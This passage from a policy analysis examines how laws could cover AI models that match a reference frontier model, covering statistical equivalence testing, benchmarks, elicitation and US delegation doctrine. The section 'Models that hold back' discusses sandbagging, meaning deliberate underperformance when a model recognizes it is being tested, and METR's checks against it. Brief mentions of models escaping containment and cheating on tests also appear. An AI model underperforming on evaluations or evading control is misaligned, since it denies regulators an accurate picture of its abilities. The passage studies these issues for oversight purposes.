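The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, some about safety and security and others about training data and copyright. The scientific panel has existed only since June. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, reports that the panel was still deciding the scope of its first projects and had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment.

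That account mentions no designation for equivalent capabilities, no decision on a rebuttal and no qualified alert. Because it is a short news item, not a register of decisions, it supports only the conclusion that the equivalence clause had probably not yet been tested publicly. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should reveal designations. It doesn't require the Commission to publish its reasoning on rebuttals, which would be more useful to developers trying to learn what "match" means.

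Political debate in the EU has focused more on the threshold than on the capability definition. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies. A higher threshold would make the capability definition more important, because more of the models that match the leading models in capability would fall below the threshold.

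### One model under a frozen and a moving reference

California's clause had a *frozen reference*, whereas the EU's definition has a *moving* one. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that the set of models that count "may change over time". To see the effect, suppose models A and L are the most advanced when A is released, and both score 100 on an open-ended scale. The best score rises by 10 points a year, A's weights never change, and the equivalence margin is 5 points.

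| Years after release | Best score | Frozen reference: within 5 points of L, or better | Moving reference: within 5 points of the best | Compute a new developer needs to match A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Covers A | Covers A | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 110 | Covers A | Leaves A out | 5 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 120 | Covers A | Leaves A out | 5 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 130 | Covers A | Leaves A out | 5 × 10^22 |

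The last column again uses Ho's best guess. At 2024 prices, the cost of matching A falls from $50 million to $50,000. The frozen clause therefore covers more developers every year, eventually including people who could not staff a compliance department. The moving clause keeps the number of covered developers small, but it stops covering A after about six months, even though A is still as capable as it was on the first day.

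Whether a frozen or a moving reference is better depends on the danger. If A can help an amateur produce a pathogen, it will be just as helpful in three years, even if better models exist by then, so a frozen reference suits this risk. Cyberattacks are less clear-cut, because defenders may have used newer models to find and fix the flaws A can exploit. A moving reference makes more sense there, and also for the worry that the newest models have undiscovered abilities.

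A moving reference is also harder to apply. A developer can keep testing against L for as long as L's weights or scores are available. Under the EU's definition, it has to know how good its competitors' best models currently are, and these may improve before it releases its own. A model planned to match the leaders could then fall outside the definition, which the developer would welcome. But a developer that expects rivals to be far ahead by release may find that they aren't, and that its model is covered after all.

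In practice the EU mixes the two. Training model A took more than 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption continues to apply to it however far it falls behind. A model with the same ability, trained in the third year with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, would be outside both the presumption and the definition. Two equally capable models would have different legal status because their developers trained them at different times.

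A drafter could also define covered models without a reference model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in a definition that *Legal Considerations* quotes, covered models with high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons. It included models that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and models qualified even if they had safeguards. This definition describes the danger directly and doesn't become outdated when the leading models improve. It wouldn't have covered a small model like E, because it required tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. Companies never had to apply it on its own, because the order's reporting duties used a placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed conditions.

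### Comparison as an exemption

The US Commerce Department used a comparison for the opposite purpose in January 2025. Its AI diffusion rule, which it later rescinded, controlled exports of the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In outline, the rule exempted any closed model less capable than the best *open-weight* model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Blocking the export of such a closed model would achieve little, because people abroad could already get a better model for free.

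An exemption of this kind can only remove models from a class that a compute threshold has already defined, so it corrects over-inclusion but does nothing about A. Its reference point also rises whenever a developer anywhere publishes a better open model, so the exemption grows and never shrinks. One release by a foreign company could free a dozen American models from control at once.

Uncertainty does less harm here than in a clause that extends coverage. A developer that isn't sure its model is weaker can apply for a license and lose some time, whereas a developer that wrongly decides a coverage clause doesn't apply has broken the law. But the drafter still has to define "weaker". A closed model could trail the best open one on general benchmarks and be well ahead of it at finding software flaws. A general comparison would then exempt the kind of model the government has most reason to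 control. A safer exemption would require the model to be weaker at each dangerous task.

### Proposals in 2026

The year's main American proposals still mostly rely on compute and money. The FRONTIER Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the regulator can raise but not lower. Anthropic (2026), in its June *Advanced AI Framework*, says that models should be covered when they are capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but it recommends a test based on compute and money. A developer is covered if it builds models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Model A meets the compute condition, but a start-up that built it would not be covered if its revenue and spending were modest.

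Anthropic acknowledges this gap in its framework. It notes that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall over time and that "it may make sense" to introduce a capability threshold then, but it doesn't propose a wording. This is a little surprising, since Anthropic's own data-retention policy contains a capability clause, though a statute would have to work for many developers and a regulator. Under the framework, an agency would review the criteria for covered developers every year and could use the review to propose a capability threshold.

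The framework compares models only to decide what a developer it already covers must publish. A developer would have to issue a *system card*, a report on a model's tests and abilities, before or when it makes a covered model generally available if that model is materially more capable in one of the listed risk areas than any it has deployed before. The same duty would apply if the model has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier one of "comparable or greater capability". These comparisons can't be used to find an outsider like A, but they are much easier than the EU's because the reference models belong to the developer, which can run the same tests on its old and new models.

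By November, Anthropic had turned these ideas into a draft federal bill and shown it to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private draft and takes its account of who is covered from the June framework. It doesn't mention any way for a model's capabilities to bring its developer under the rules, though the bill's own definition could differ. Capability matters later, when the Commerce Department wants to halt a model. It could ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, but only if the model creates a foreseeable risk of disaster in the near future. A disaster means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control. If the bill keeps the framework's scope, a small company's model could pose that risk without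 the company being subject to the rules for covered developers.

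## Measuring whether two models are equally capable

None of these capability clauses specifies how a regulator should test whether one model matches another. The regulator could compare their scores on the same benchmark, but equally capable models will rarely get exactly the same score, and close scores may still hide a difference in ability. The regulator therefore has to decide how large a difference in ability it will tolerate, and how sure it must be that the actual difference is no larger.

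### Three findings that are easy to confuse

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equally good, and rejects that assumption only if their scores differ by more than chance could plausibly explain. Otherwise, the result is "no significant difference". This is poor evidence that the models are equally good, because a comparison based on few questions can miss large differences. For example, if one model gets 16 of 20 questions right and another gets 11, the difference is not significant.

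*Equivalence testing* starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least the equivalence margin, and calls them equivalent only if the results rule this out. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof: "Equivalence must be demonstrated." The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests. As *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) explains, one test must rule out a difference of at least the margin in one direction, and the other must rule it out in the opposite direction.

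A tester can calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true difference in about 90% of repeated evaluations, and check that all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two tests has a 5% risk of error.

A *non-inferiority test* can show that a candidate is not worse than L by more than the margin. Unlike an equivalence test, it sets no limit on how much better the candidate can be. A clause that covers models with similar "or greater" capability needs this test, because a candidate that beats L by 12 points would fail an equivalence test with a five-point margin.

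### The same scores, opposite verdicts

Suppose L answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and a candidate answers 77%. The regulator has set a margin of five points in advance. If the two models answered different questions, the tester has to treat the results as independent samples. The standard error of the difference is then:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 1,000) = 1.84 points

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, so it runs from about −6.0 to 0.0. The candidate might be six points weaker than L, which is outside the margin.

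Now suppose both models answered the same 1,000 questions. Both were right on 725 and both were wrong on 155, and those questions don't show which model is better. Only L was right on 75 (7.5%), and only the candidate was right on 45 (4.5%). Exactly one model was right on 12% of the questions, and the standard error depends on that share:

√((0.12 − 0.03²) / 1,000) = 1.09 points

| | Independent samples | Same questions |
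|---|---|---|
| 90% interval for candidate minus L | −6.0 to 0.0 | −4.8 to −1.2 |
| Significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Equivalent within five points? | Not shown | Yes |
| No worse by more than five points? | Not shown | Yes |

With the same questions, the candidate is both measurably weaker than L and equivalent to it, because the difference is detectable but small. *NOLLI* (2026) reports a real case, using puzzles in English and Korean. All 12 models tested were equivalent across the two languages within a margin of ten points, but four of them had a measurable gap, of up to 4.8 points. The paper calls such results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

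If the regulator has only the independent samples, whether the law covers this candidate depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must show that the candidate is within five points of L, the candidate is not covered, because the true gap might be six points. If the developer must show that the candidate is more than five points weaker than L, the candidate is covered, because the true gap might be zero.

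The side without the burden of proof benefits from a short, noisy test, so neither side should choose the number of questions. A law could also treat an undecided result as a reason to test further. With independent samples, the same percentages on about 2,300 questions would have been enough to show equivalence.

### The margin and the number of questions

AI developers often claim that two models are equivalent without defining "equivalent". Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a model compressed to take up less memory performs as well as the original. None stated in advance a numerical margin, the largest difference that would still count as equivalent. The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested ten pairs of models at several margins. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02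 on its measure of prediction error, and all ten were at 0.03. A regulator that picked the margin after seeing the scores could therefore decide whether the models counted as equivalent.

The translation study used a margin of three points out of 100, partly because that is only about a fifth of a standard deviation in its scores. A law should instead set the margin at the largest loss of ability that would still leave the candidate about as harmful as L. A five-point drop can also matter more at higher scores. A fall from 55% to 50% changes little, while a fall from 99% to 94% multiplies the errors by six.

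Singh gives a formula for the number of questions, n, where d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right and m is the margin:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)² × d

For the benchmark MMLU, d is typically 14% when one model is a compressed version of the other. Testing with a two-point margin then takes 2,164 questions, and a one-point margin takes four times as many. Singh intends these numbers to give two truly equal models an 80% chance of passing, which is correct for a one-sided test that only checks whether one model is worse by more than the margin. An equivalence test has to rule out a difference that large in either direction, so 2,164 questions give only about a 60% chance, and an 80% chance takes about 3,000.

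Separately built models, like A and L, will usually disagree on more questions than a model and its compressed copy, although capable models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the disagreement a little. If exactly one of the two models were right on 25% of the questions in the worked example, the interval would be −5.6 to −0.4, and the candidate would no longer pass. Even at 12%, a candidate that was truly three points weaker would pass only about 57% of the time.

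Two models with nearly equal scores can also disagree on many questions. Singh compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 math questions, repeating the comparison five times. They averaged 74.28% and 73.70%, but on 17.66% of the questions one was right and the other wrong. An equivalence test compares averages, so it can't show that two models are good at the same things.

### One scale for many benchmarks

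A regulator will often have to compare models that haven't taken the same tests. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines 41 benchmarks this way, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

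Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 145 should score 48% and one with an ECI of 150 should score 72%. WeirdML is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, so the same two models should score 49% and 59%.

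Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Among models released by early August 2026, Epoch AI ranks Claude Fable 5 highest, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval spans about five and a half months of progress.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 157.3, with an interval from 154.7 to 159.7. This overlaps slightly with Fable 5's interval, but the overlap doesn't show that the models are equivalent. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 90% interval for Kimi K3 minus Fable 5 is about −9.2 to −1.1. With a margin of five points, neither a regulator nor Moonshot could show whether Kimi K3 matches Fable 5.

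Using the index in a law would raise another problem. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together, and it notes that a model's score may shift slightly when new results for other models come in. A candidate could then cross a legal threshold even if nobody had changed or retested it. To prevent this, the law would have to refer to a fixed edition of the index.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model, which works fairly well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main common factor accounted for only about half of the variation in scores. A smaller, borderline significant factor was associated with doing well on computer-based tasks and poorly on vision and very hard math, and the five models that scored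 highest on it were all versions of Claude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. Two models with equal ECI scores are probably comparable overall, but one may be much better than the other at a particular task.

### Model E and dangerous skills

Model E is as good as L at finding software flaws and weaker at everything else. Suppose an index averages 40 benchmarks, one of which is about software flaws. L scores 80 on all of them, while E scores 80 on that one and 50 on the rest. E's average is 50.75, about 29 points below L's, so E would fall outside any reasonable margin.

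Epoch AI's general index may not measure E's strength at all. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists five groups of benchmarks in the index: coding, math, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says the index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 of them to build a separate Cyber ECI. A model can have a Cyber ECI without a general one, which would be useful for measuring E.

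Even "cybersecurity" is too broad a category. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between finding a flaw and writing code that exploits it. Most of the benchmarks Epoch AI gathered measure exploiting flaws, and it judged Claude Mythos Preview a major advance at that skill. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

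As of June 2026, leading models had nearly mastered every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. Finding these flaws is the skill that makes E dangerous, so a regulator would have to build its own test. The regulator could use code with recently discovered, unpublished flaws, give each model the same budget, and count false alarms as well as flaws found.

The test would also need enough tasks. CVE-Bench, which measures exploitation, has only 40. If E and L each solved two tasks that the other didn't, and agreed on the remaining 36, their scores would be equal, but the 90% interval would extend 8.2 points each way, so they would fail a test with a five-point margin. ExploitGym, with 898 tasks, is large enough.

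A general comparison is still worth making, because it can cover a model with dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test.

### Tests that are too easy or no longer secret

Two models are most likely to look equally capable on a test that is too easy for both. By Epoch AI's formula, models with ECI scores of 165 and 170 should get about 98.4% and 99.4% on ARC-AGI. The models are more than four months of progress apart, but their ARC-AGI scores would differ by only about one percentage point.

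This happened with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which some people considered about equally good at cybersecurity. Many of the benchmarks they compared were close to *saturated*, meaning the models scored near the maximum. Some results also came from an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. When Epoch AI included newer benchmarks and results for the April version, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

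A benchmark's highest achievable score may be well below 100%. ExploitGym's developers estimate that only 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities allow the attack the benchmark requires. If the true figure is 65%, a model that scores 60% has solved 92% of the solvable tasks. Regulators can discard benchmarks on which both models are near the ceiling, but then somebody has to keep writing harder ones.

Leaked questions cause a different error, because a model that saw the answers in training can appear to match L without having L's ability. Private questions help, though a difference between public and private results doesn't prove a leak. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. METR (2026) found that excluding the public tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon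 from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate because the public tasks included several of a kind at which Opus 4.6 is especially good.

### Scoring, budgets and effort

Small choices in how a tester runs a benchmark can affect scores more than differences between models do. On a set of math problems, Singh changed only the rule that software used to extract the final answer from a model's text, and the score for the same text rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

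Developers also allow different numbers of attempts. In the results that Epoch AI collected, some cybersecurity scores give the share of tasks a model solves in one try, while Anthropic allowed eight tries on one benchmark and OpenAI allowed 12 on another. A model with a 20% chance of success on every try would succeed at least once in eight tries 83% of the time. In practice, extra tries help more on some tasks than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A regulator therefore can't convert between single-try and multiple-try scores, and has to run both models under the same rules.

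Testing both models under the same rules doesn't always mean giving them the same number of tokens. If E costs a twentieth as much per token as L, an attacker with $1,000 can use 20 times as many tokens with E. Comparing the models at equal cost better reflects the real danger, and testing at both a small and a large budget would show whether models that match at one also match at the other.

Elicitation is harder to equalize. Testers usually know L better, and the tools they built for it may not suit the candidate. The candidate's developer knows how to get the most out of its model, but has little reason to do so in a test that could bring the model under the law. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from many benchmarks, deals with differences in tools by keeping whichever setup gave each model its highest success rate. METR chooses and adjusts the setup on a small set of practice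 tasks, then measures performance on separate tasks, so that it doesn't pick a setup that did well on the test only by chance.

METR then runs about 1,000 attempts, checks whether the model had enough tokens, and looks for cases where it cheated to get a passing score. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. The result is only a lower bound, since another tester might get better performance from the same model. The law should therefore require the developer to hand over its best setup and let the regulator try to improve on it.

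### Models that hold back

A developer could submit a deliberately weakened version, or a model might do worse when it recognizes that someone is testing it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks METR used on GPT-5 before its release. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

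Both checks depend on the developer's cooperation, and reading a model's reasoning won't help if the model deliberately underperforms without writing that down. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. A regulator can also fine-tune the candidate briefly on similar tasks and test it again. A large jump in its score may mean that the model was hiding an ability or that it has just learned one. The difference hardly matters for coverage, because anyone with the weights could produce the same jump.

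### Why time horizons are too imprecise

Time horizons express ability in hours of human work, which could make them useful in a law, but the measurements can be very uncertain. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A larger set of tasks reduced the interval's upper limit from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in that set that take eight hours or more, and most of the other times were estimates. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

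METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and it often changes the result by a factor of two in either direction. If L's estimate were ten hours and A's were seven, neither side could prove much from those two numbers. METR calculates each model's interval separately. A regulator could instead repeatedly draw a random sample of tasks, use each sample for both models, and calculate the ratio of their time horizons. An unusually hard sample would lower both time horizons, so the interval for the ratio should usually be narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

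A margin would still be hard to set. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that two models match if their time horizons are within a factor of two would be stricter in one part of the scale than in another.

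### A minimum test protocol

A regulator could use the following procedure to decide whether a candidate is at least about as capable as L:

1. Before testing, publish the exact version of L, the margins, the number of questions and the rule for undecided results.
2. Test the weights that the developer has released or plans to release, with outside filters switched off and refusals removed from both models.
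3. Find the best setup for each model on practice tasks, with equal effort, and then stop adjusting it.
4. Give both models the same new, private questions, with the same scoring rules and number of attempts, at a small and a large budget in dollars.
5. Discard any benchmark on which both models score above 90% of the real ceiling or below 10%.
6. Compare the models question by question, separately for general ability and for each dangerous skill.
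7. Cover the candidate if the whole interval for any comparison is above the margin (−5 points, for example), and leave it out if every interval is entirely below. In all other cases, run one more round of a size fixed in advance, then apply the rule for undecided results.

If a match on any one test is enough to bring a model under the law, the risk of a false match increases. Suppose there are five independent tests, one for general ability and four for dangerous skills, and each uses a 90% interval. A candidate exactly at the margin on all five then has a 23% chance of matching on at least one by chance. Using 98% intervals reduces this to about 5%.

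Suppose the regulator tests the models on about 2,000 general questions and 900 tasks on software flaws, and gets these 98% intervals for each candidate's score minus L's. Any candidate within five points of L on the other dangerous skills is also within five points of L on general ability.

| Model | General ability | Finding software flaws | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.2 to +1.4 | −3.0 to +2.4 | Covered |
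| B | −6.3 to −2.7 | −8.1 to −2.7 | Undecided |
| C | −0.6 to +0.8 | −1.0 to +1.2 | Covered |
| D | −34 to −28 | −42 to −34 | Not covered |
| E | −28 to −22 | −1.9 to +3.5 | Covered for this skill |

The protocol covers A but not D. It covers C because the regulator removes L's refusals before comparing L with C. It covers E only if the law accepts a match on a single dangerous skill and isn't limited to general-purpose models.

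B is the hard case because its general score is 4.5 points below L's, just inside the five-point margin. If further testing showed the same gap, the regulator would need about 26,000 questions to show that B is within the margin. Few regulators could write that many new questions for one model, so B's status would probably depend on the rule for undecided results.

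## Fair notice and who decides

The capability tests leave B's status open even after thousands of questions, and B's developer couldn't have run any of them before training B. This gives opponents of a similarity clause a legal objection, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People must be able to find out what the law requires of them before they act.
2. Developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.
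3. Similarity is a matter of degree.
4. A similarity clause therefore punishes developers for something they could not have foreseen.

### Which act needs the warning

The first premise is good law, and Judge Babcock dismissed *Forbes* because of it. But it requires warning only before the act that the law regulates, and a drafter can choose that act. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that nobody can measure most capabilities until after training. A capability definition is therefore a poor basis for regulating how developers build models, but it can support rules that apply between training and release. If the law requires a developer to report any model that is as capable as L before releasing it, the developer can test the finished model first. The objection was much stronger against SB 1047 because that bill's duties began before training.

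How much warning the US Constitution requires also depends on the penalty. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court tolerated more vagueness in economic regulation than in criminal law, partly because a business can study the rules in advance and often ask an agency what they mean. A clause that leads to a fine for a missing report would probably be treated this leniently, but one that leads to prison would not.

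### What developers can forecast

The second premise is overstated, because developers rarely spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run without first forecasting how the model will perform. They train a series of small models with the same methods, fit a scaling law to the results and extrapolate. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final prediction error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also forecast GPT-4's success rate on some short programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth, but found other abilities hard to predict.

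Even with an imprecise forecast, most developers can judge whether their model is likely to be covered. Suppose the equivalence margin is five points, and forecasts of a model's score relative to L have a standard error of four points. A's developer, aiming to match L exactly, would estimate an 89% chance of coverage. A developer that expects its model to score 12 points below L would estimate a 4% chance. The chance is between 10% and 90% only for developers that expect their model to score between level with L and about 10 points below it.

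Tests during training can narrow this range. Developers save snapshots of a model as they train it, and they could run a regulator's practice questions on each one. If tests halfway through cut the standard error to two points, real doubt would remain only for models on course to score between about 2.4 and 7.6 points behind L. B, which finished 4.5 points behind, would still be in doubt.

Forecasts are less reliable for a single skill than for average performance across many benchmarks. E's developer was training for one skill and had a fair idea of how the model would turn out. A developer is more likely to be surprised if it builds a general model and later discovers that the model is very good at breaking into computers. Tests of early snapshots also tend to underestimate the finished model, because much of the training that makes a model useful comes at the end.

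De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, argues that a developer should be able to predict whether the government will review its model before the training run is complete. Under a capability clause, most developers could do that if the regulator published the test, but few could otherwise.

### Degree and vagueness

The third premise is true but proves little. Income and speed are also matters of degree, and the law deals with them by setting a number. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague when it leaves unclear which fact the government has to prove, and that difficulty in proving a clearly stated fact doesn't make the law vague.

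The chemists in *Forbes* knew the exact structure of AET and still disagreed about whether it was substantially similar to a listed drug. If a law instead covers models that score within five points of L on a published test, people may not know whether B is covered, but they will agree that B's score would settle it. New York's phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" had no test and no margin, so it was open to the same vagueness objection as the drug law in *Forbes*.

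The conclusion also fails if duties begin only when an agency designates a model, as they can in the EU. A developer then breaks no law by training or releasing the model before designation. It still faces a business risk, since A's developer could spend $50 million in good faith and then learn that it has to wait months before selling the model. This is a serious cost, and investors will take it into account, but the developer isn't being punished for failing to predict the designation.

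### Who makes the first decision

A law can let developers decide first whether their models are covered and penalize mistakes later. It can have an agency designate covered models in advance. Or it can presume that certain models are covered and let their developers prove otherwise.

| | Self-assessment | Designation | Rebuttable presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of doubt | The developer, which complies needlessly or risks a penalty | The public, until the agency acts | The developer, until it rebuts the presumption |
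| Who bears the cost of a missed model | The public, and the developer if the agency finds out | The public | The public, if nothing triggers the presumption |
| Effect on small developers | They need lawyers and testers | They do little unless the agency names them | They pay for tests if the presumption applies |
| Effect on open-weight releases | Fear of penalties may prevent some, and mistakes are permanent | The agency may act too late | Release waits for the rebuttal |

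**Self-assessment** leaves the decision to developers, who know their own models best. But *Legal Considerations* warns that an uncertain definition leads some companies to comply out of excessive caution and others to break the law by accident. A large company can easily file an unnecessary report, but a small one can't even run a fair comparison with L. If L is closed, only its developer can switch off its filters and refusals. Self-assessment is therefore reasonable only if the regulator publishes L's scores and the questions, or runs the comparison itself.

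Mistakes are worse with open weights. If a developer wrongly concludes that its model is weaker than L and publishes the weights, they can't be recalled, even if the developer is fined. Heavy penalties would make developers more careful, but would also lead some to keep harmless models closed.

**Designation** gives the clearest notice, but the agency has to find and test the models. METR usually takes one to two weeks per model. At that pace, a single team would need 4.5 to 9 years to test the 235 models above 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI projects for 2030. The US government's testing center is not ready for this. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. Its whole budget would come to about $43,000 for each of the 235 models.

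An agency can also abuse the power to designate. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a federal judge found the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "illegal and baseless". That designation concerned a company, not the capabilities of a model, and the court corrected it. But the dispute had begun in February, and a model can lose much of its commercial value in six months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, but Rozenshtein notes that he also wants protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

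A presumption works well when the trigger is easy to check and most of the models it wrongly covers are easy to clear. If the trigger is 10^25 FLOP, D's developer could rebut the presumption with a short test, because D is about 30 points behind L. B is too close to the margin for any practical test to settle its status, so the presumption decides whether B is covered. A rebuttal costs a small company no less than a large one, which is a good reason for the government to pay for a small developer's first test.

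The First Amendment may limit the use of a presumption. If courts treat publishing a model's weights as speech, a law that requires permission to publish them would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal. A presumption that blocks release until the developer rebuts it reverses that burden. A presumption that only requires the developer to file a report would be easier to defend.

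De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum period for government review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This protects developers from an agency that never answers. The deadline is riskier for open weights than for a model on a company's own servers, because nobody can recall the weights if the agency misses the deadline by mistake. A court could grant the agency a short extension for open-weight models.

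### Advance rulings, safe harbors and knowledge

An *advance ruling* would let a developer describe a planned model to the agency, including details such as its compute, training method and forecast scores, and find out whether the law will apply. The ruling should come by a deadline and bind the agency as long as the finished model fits the description. If a developer honestly forecast that its model would score 12 points below L, but it scored only two points below, the ruling would lapse, but the developer would owe nothing for having relied on it. The agency could publish summaries without trade secrets so that other developers learned which models the law covers.

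A *safe harbor* protects anyone who follows stated steps. The simplest one would exempt every model trained with less than, say, 10^24 FLOP, but this would reopen the gap that the similarity clause was supposed to close. At Ho's best guess, a developer could match A with that much compute in 1.7 years, and E may already be below the threshold.

A better safe harbor would protect developers from penalties without exempting their models. It would apply to a developer that ran the published tests honestly, kept the results and promptly reported any match. If the agency later showed that the model was as capable as L, the duties would apply from then on, with no fine for the earlier period.

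A *knowledge requirement*, paired with a duty to test, would limit penalties to developers that knew their model matched L or had good reason to know. Evidence of knowledge could include internal forecasts, test results and advertising. For example, a start-up that tells customers its model is as good as L would find it hard to deny that it knew of the match.

### Can Congress leave the definition to an agency?

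Somebody has to choose the reference models, write the tests and update both as models improve. Congress is too slow for this job, so it would probably give it to an agency. *Legal Considerations*, which the Institute for Law & AI published soon after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, examines how far US law allows Congress to delegate it.

Until 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this rule, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means and follow the agency only if its reasoning persuades them.

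The paper's example is a dispute over the phrase "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy defined it as a motor of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small. A court upheld the definition under *Chevron* because it found the statute ambiguous and the definition reasonable. Today a court that found no delegation of authority would itself decide which definition was better.

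"Similar" is at least as ambiguous as "small". If a statute covered "models similar to L" and an agency interpreted this to mean within five points of L, the developer of a model 4.5 points behind L could ask a court to adopt a narrower meaning. Congress can largely prevent this by expressly directing the agency to define "similar". That power also has to be broad enough, because an agency with authority to update a compute threshold may not be able to add a capability test when compute stops being a good guide.

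But Congress can't make the power unlimited. Under the *nondelegation doctrine*, Congress may not give its lawmaking power to an agency, but it may let one write rules if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This standard is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. *Legal Considerations* warned that the Court might adopt the stricter view from Justice Gorsuch's 2019 dissent in *Gundy v. United States*, which would require Congress to make the policy decisions and leave only the details to agencies.

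The *major questions doctrine* is a greater risk for a clause meant to cover A. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency has needed clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The paper describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security update the "technical conditions" for covered models. Ten years later, developers learn to build leading models with little compute, and the bureau adds a capability threshold. A skeptical court could rule that Congress had never clearly authorized the expansion. Congress can avoid this by stating in the statute that the agency may cover a model based on its capabilities, however little compute its developer used.

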